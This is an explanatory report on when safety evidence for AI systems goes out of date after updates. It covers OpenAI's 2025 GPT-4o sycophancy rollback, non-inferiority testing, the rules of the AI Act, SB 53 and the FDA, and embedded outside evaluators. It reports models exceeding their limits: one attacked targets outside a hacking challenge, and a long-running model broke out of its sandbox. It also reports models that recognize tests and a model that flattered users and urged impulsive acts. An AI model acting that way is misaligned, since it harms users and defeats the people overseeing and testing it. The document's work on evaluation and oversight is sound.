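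Both descriptions of the courier case are accurate, so responsibility depends on who could have known. A developer can't foresee one courier's advice to its customers, but the shop might have heard about it. By contrast, a developer with millions of users knows that some of them talk to the model for hours, so a safety claim based on short exchanges was too broad from the start. A claim based on tests that the model can recognize was also too broad, because the testers themselves created the unusual condition.

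In a test that OpenAI also reports, the UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules excluded the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The remedy people choose depends on how they explain the attacks. An operator who blames the environment will add the explicit exclusion to the rules, which takes little effort and prevents most of the attacks. A developer who blames inadequate testing will conclude that the model hasn't learned to respect unstated limits, and will keep training it. It makes sense to do both, since operators will sometimes forget to add the exclusion, and Astra attacked outside targets in two runs despite it.

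After its long-running model broke out of the sandbox, OpenAI largely accepted that its tests had been too narrow. OpenAI says it paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows a whole run instead of single actions. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI could act without first settling who was responsible, because it had built the model, run the tests and employed the users. When a developer, a host and a shop each control one part, they could list in their contracts the kinds of input that the tests covered and who must test a new kind when it appears.

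## When does a change make earlier safety evidence out of date?

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model. The update had done well in testing, but four days later the company started to withdraw it because it flattered people, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed a few days later and gave much more detail about training and testing.

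### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. Training scores the model's responses using several reward signals and makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). If that's right, the harm came largely from the changes interacting, and testing each one separately could not have revealed it.

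The combined update also did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' positive response.

That A/B test had a weakness that random assignment can't fix. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model that had learned to please people would score well in both training and the test. The test was fair evidence that users liked the new version, but it couldn't show whether the model was giving them good advice.

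By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The prompt edit made the cause harder to identify from outside. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator compared what he claimed were the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the prompt as an emergency measure, so a difference between the two prompts doesn't show that the old one caused the problem.

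OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when the A/B results look good. The company hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It now promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models, subtle or not.

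The model was called GPT-4o throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that researchers who had evaluated it a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied. Some probably did, perhaps including results from arithmetic tests, but tests of how the model responds to somebody in distress had to be repeated. By then OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, so anyone who relied on such tests needed a rule for when to run them again.

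### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

The lack of a statistically significant difference between the old and new versions is not enough reason to keep the old evidence. Suppose the shop tests each version on 200 requests. The old assistant fails on 4 (2%) and the new one on 8 (4%). The standard error of the difference is about 1.7 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a rise of 2 points, and the shop finds no significant difference.

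But the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 5.3. The test was too small to show whether the failure rate rose at all, and it may have more than tripled. This rule also rewards careless testing, because the fewer requests a company tries, the less likely it is to find a difference.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug is about as good as an established one. They use a non-inferiority test, which starts from the opposite assumption. The researchers choose a margin δ, the largest loss they would accept, and assume that the new treatment is worse by at least that much. The new treatment passes only if the data make this assumption implausible. For a failure rate, the new version passes if

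(new rate − old rate) + 1.645 × standard error < δ.

The number 1.645 limits the chance of passing a version that is worse by the full margin to 5%. If both versions really have the same failure rate p, the number of samples needed for each is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · 2p(1 − p) / δ²,

where 0.842 gives the new version an 80% chance of passing. With a failure rate of 2% and a tolerated rise of 1 point, this is

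6.185 × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 2,425 samples for each version.

If the old assistant fails on 48 of its 2,425 requests, the new one passes the test only if it fails on 55 or fewer. A version that is half a percentage point worse, which the shop has decided it can tolerate, will fail the test about two times in three. The shop can reduce these unnecessary failures by testing more requests.

An equivalence test sets a limit on change in both directions. It suits a refusal rate, where a rise could mean the assistant has become less useful and a fall could mean it has become less safe. The standard method runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction, and requires the new version to pass both. With the figures above, this takes about 3,360 samples for each version.

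### Choosing the margin

The shop can't determine from statistics how large δ should be. If the shop handles a million requests a month, a rise of 1 percentage point means 10,000 more failures a month. That may be acceptable when a failure is a clumsy sentence, but not when it's dangerous advice about medicines. Halving δ quadruples the required sample to about 9,700.

Testing for rare, serious behavior requires far larger samples. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a tolerated rise of another 1 in 10,000, the formula gives roughly 124,000 samples for each version. Developers can instead use deliberately difficult prompts, where failures are more common. The margin then applies to those prompts, and a rise of 1 percentage point on them could correspond to almost any change in ordinary use.

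Testing many behaviors makes it hard for even an unchanged model to pass every test. OpenAI graded responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior in its replay study. If each had its own test with an 80% chance of passing, and the results were independent, an unchanged model would pass all 20 only about 1% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 6,100 samples per version for each behavior, at the 2% failure rate and 1-point margin used above.

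Small losses can also add up. If the shop compares each version only with the one before it, five updates that each raise the failure rate by 0.3 percentage points could all pass, even though together they would raise it from 2% to 3.5%. The shop should therefore also compare each new version with the last one that had a full evaluation, using the older version's stored answers if the provider has withdrawn it.

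### Testing in tiers

A full evaluation after every change would be very expensive, so the shop could start with cheap checks. It could run a behavioral fingerprint every day, read the provider's changelog, and keep hashes of its own prompts and tool definitions. If it detects a change, it would test the behaviors that the change could plausibly affect. If the assistant fails those tests, the shop would pay for a full evaluation, including experts who try to make the assistant misbehave.

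Some invented numbers show why this can work. Suppose 2% of changes are harmful, and an uncaught harmful change costs the shop $2 million on average. A full evaluation costs $50,000 and always finds the harm. A targeted test costs $1,000. Harmful changes fail it 95% of the time and harmless ones 20% of the time, as in the non-inferiority test above.

| Policy | Average testing cost per change | Average harm avoided per change |
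|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation after every change | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Targeted test, then full evaluation if it fails | $11,750 | $38,000 |

The tiered policy avoids almost as much harm for less than a quarter of the cost. Full evaluations are worth their cost here, even though about nine in ten would still find nothing wrong.

The 95% is the weak point because it holds only if the targeted tests measure the behavior that got worse, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. If the tests covered only half of the harmful changes, and the other half failed a test by chance 20% of the time, the shop would miss more than two fifths of all harmful changes. So an experienced tester's feeling that the model is "off" should be enough to trigger the next tier, even if nobody can quantify it. Some changes should probably go straight to a full evaluation, such as giving the assistant its first tool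 that can spend money, or offering it to children.

Repeating the full evaluation on fixed dates also helps to catch what the cheaper tests miss. If it is repeated every three months, a harmful change that arrives on a random day goes unnoticed for about six weeks on average. Ristea and Mavroudis object that auditors who can't tell whether a system has changed have to keep re-auditing it for no known reason, which is costly. That is a good argument against relying on fixed dates alone, but full evaluations can be fairly infrequent when they are a backup to a detector.

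Chauvin and colleagues want providers to disclose every systematic change that affects outputs. Disclosure takes much less work than retesting, and customers often know better than the provider which changes matter, as when GPT-4 began to put a capital letter in its bracketed answers.

Disclosing every lasting change might overwhelm customers with notices. If a provider rotates requests among hundreds of slightly different server configurations, an entry for each would be useless, and customers would soon stop reading them. Detailed notes about a safety filter could also help people get around it. A dated entry that names the component and links to a few before-and-after measurements would avoid most of these problems, and the provider could give auditors the sensitive details privately. Disclosing every lasting change still seems easier to justify than retesting after every one.

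### What the law requires after a change

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a system in a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, must go through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. It needs another assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

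A shop's support assistant isn't normally high-risk, but it would become so if the shop started using it to rank job applicants. The shop would then take on a provider's legal duties, even though it hadn't changed any code. But if customers start asking a high-risk system different questions, nobody has modified it. The Act deals with that through a separate duty to monitor how high-risk systems perform after release.

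The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate those models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's guidelines treat later training by the same provider as part of the same model's life, so these duties continue through every update.

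A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. This threshold is easy to apply, but it's a poor measure of how much the model's behavior has changed. A little extra training can do a lot of damage, as it did to the small model that Kaplan trained on harmful medical advice.

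The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires companies that sign it to write a report for each model with systemic risk, explaining why the risks are acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. A company that signs must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risks have been materially undermined. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, a material change in how people use the model, serious incidents, and signs that the original evaluations were less valid than they seemed. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

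California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model of this size or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The statute doesn't define "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough. Two companies could therefore treat the same kind of update differently and both obey the law. Ristea and Mavroudis describe SB 53 as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification, but the justification the statute explicitly requires is for changes to the safety framework.

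The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize some changes to AI medical software in advance. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, describing the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

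For example, the maker of a program that finds fractures might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided the share of fractures it finds doesn't fall by more than 1 percentage point. That would be a non-inferiority test with a margin chosen before anyone sees the results.

| Rules | New weights | Changed harness | Changed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | New assessment if the change is unplanned and affects compliance | Same test, since the rule covers the whole system | New assessment if the intended purpose changes |
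| EU Code of Practice | Update the report if the case for acceptable risk is materially weaker | Same test; new tools are among the examples | Same test; changed use is among the examples |
| SB 53 | New report if "substantially modified" | Depends mainly on the company's own criteria | No explicit trigger for a new report |
| FDA change control plan | Allowed if the plan covers it | Allowed if the plan covers it | A new intended use generally needs a new application |

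The Code fits the problem best, because it also covers cases where evidence goes out of date even though the model stays the same. But much depends on the company's judgment of what is material, and that judgment can be wrong. OpenAI, for example, underestimated its April 2025 update, which it had expected to be subtle.

The FDA's method leaves less room for that kind of misjudgment, but it works best for a product with one purpose and a clear measure of success. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general assistant. If OpenAI had written a plan to train on user feedback and listed all the tests it then had, the flattering version would probably have met the plan's conditions.

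Regulators also need to know which version of a system they are investigating. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualized images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded that xAI correct the problem. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem. An investigator would need to identify both versions to check that the fix worked.

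### Whether outsiders tested the version people use

A developer may let outsiders test a model before a big launch. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In its reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

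Testing a launch candidate is better than testing an early checkpoint, which may still go through a lot of training. Even then, customers may get the same weights with a different system prompt, filter or router, and the provider can change any part of the system after release, as OpenAI did with its image fix for GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

Incremental updates may get no outside testing. In 2025, OpenAI reserved outside red teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful behavior, for frontier models and risky new product features. An update to an existing model's personality didn't clearly fit either category. By May 2025, an outside test from GPT-4o's launch a year earlier could therefore have predated five major updates.

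Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticizes last-minute testing for a different reason. It argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. A test just before launch comes too late to catch those risks, and it can't cover changes that come afterward.

Testers can partly close the second gap by rerunning some of their prompts through the public endpoint on launch day. A non-inferiority test can then show whether the public version does at least nearly as well as the one they evaluated. Repeating the same prompts every month would show how long that remains true. But testing through the endpoint can't reveal what the company changed, so someone would have to inspect the system itself to find out.

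### What embedded evaluators can see

In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with access much like an employee's. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the promise covered training, evaluation and deployment.

Anthropic was the first of the two to announce a team. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces this kind of access for staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can require limited redactions but can't veto the reports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the planned access as comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. So whether METR would learn about a retrained filter or an edited prompt depends largely on whether those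 teams would.

METR's first report from this work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A report on deployment changes could be redacted in the same way, so readers might learn that an update had weakened a safeguard without seeing which component changed or how METR found out.

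OpenAI's program is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the first assessments concern models "during training and internal use". METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will help monitor and debug training.

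Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses "deployment" to mean OpenAI's own use of its models. Apollo's six evaluators will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control. They might find a change that also reaches customers, but tracking such changes isn't their task.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab's access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce may publish results only about released models. The four 2026 updates to OpenAI's "chat-latest" alias came 43 to 62 days apart, so the whole six-week pilot could fall between two updates.

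Critics have focused on assessors' limited access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. These limits matter for deployment changes because engineers may well discuss a small prompt edit in chat long before it appears in any formal document. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

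Giving evaluators a longer assignment would help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every three months. Apollo proposes building assessments around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove, and one such claim could be "customers are getting the system we tested". An evaluator with the right access could compare the hash of the weights in service with the hash in the test records, then list every change to the prompts, filters and routing since the test. Running a sample of the old tests through the route that customers use would show whether those changes had affected the results. The evaluator could also ask the company's expert testers whether they had noticed anything unusual.
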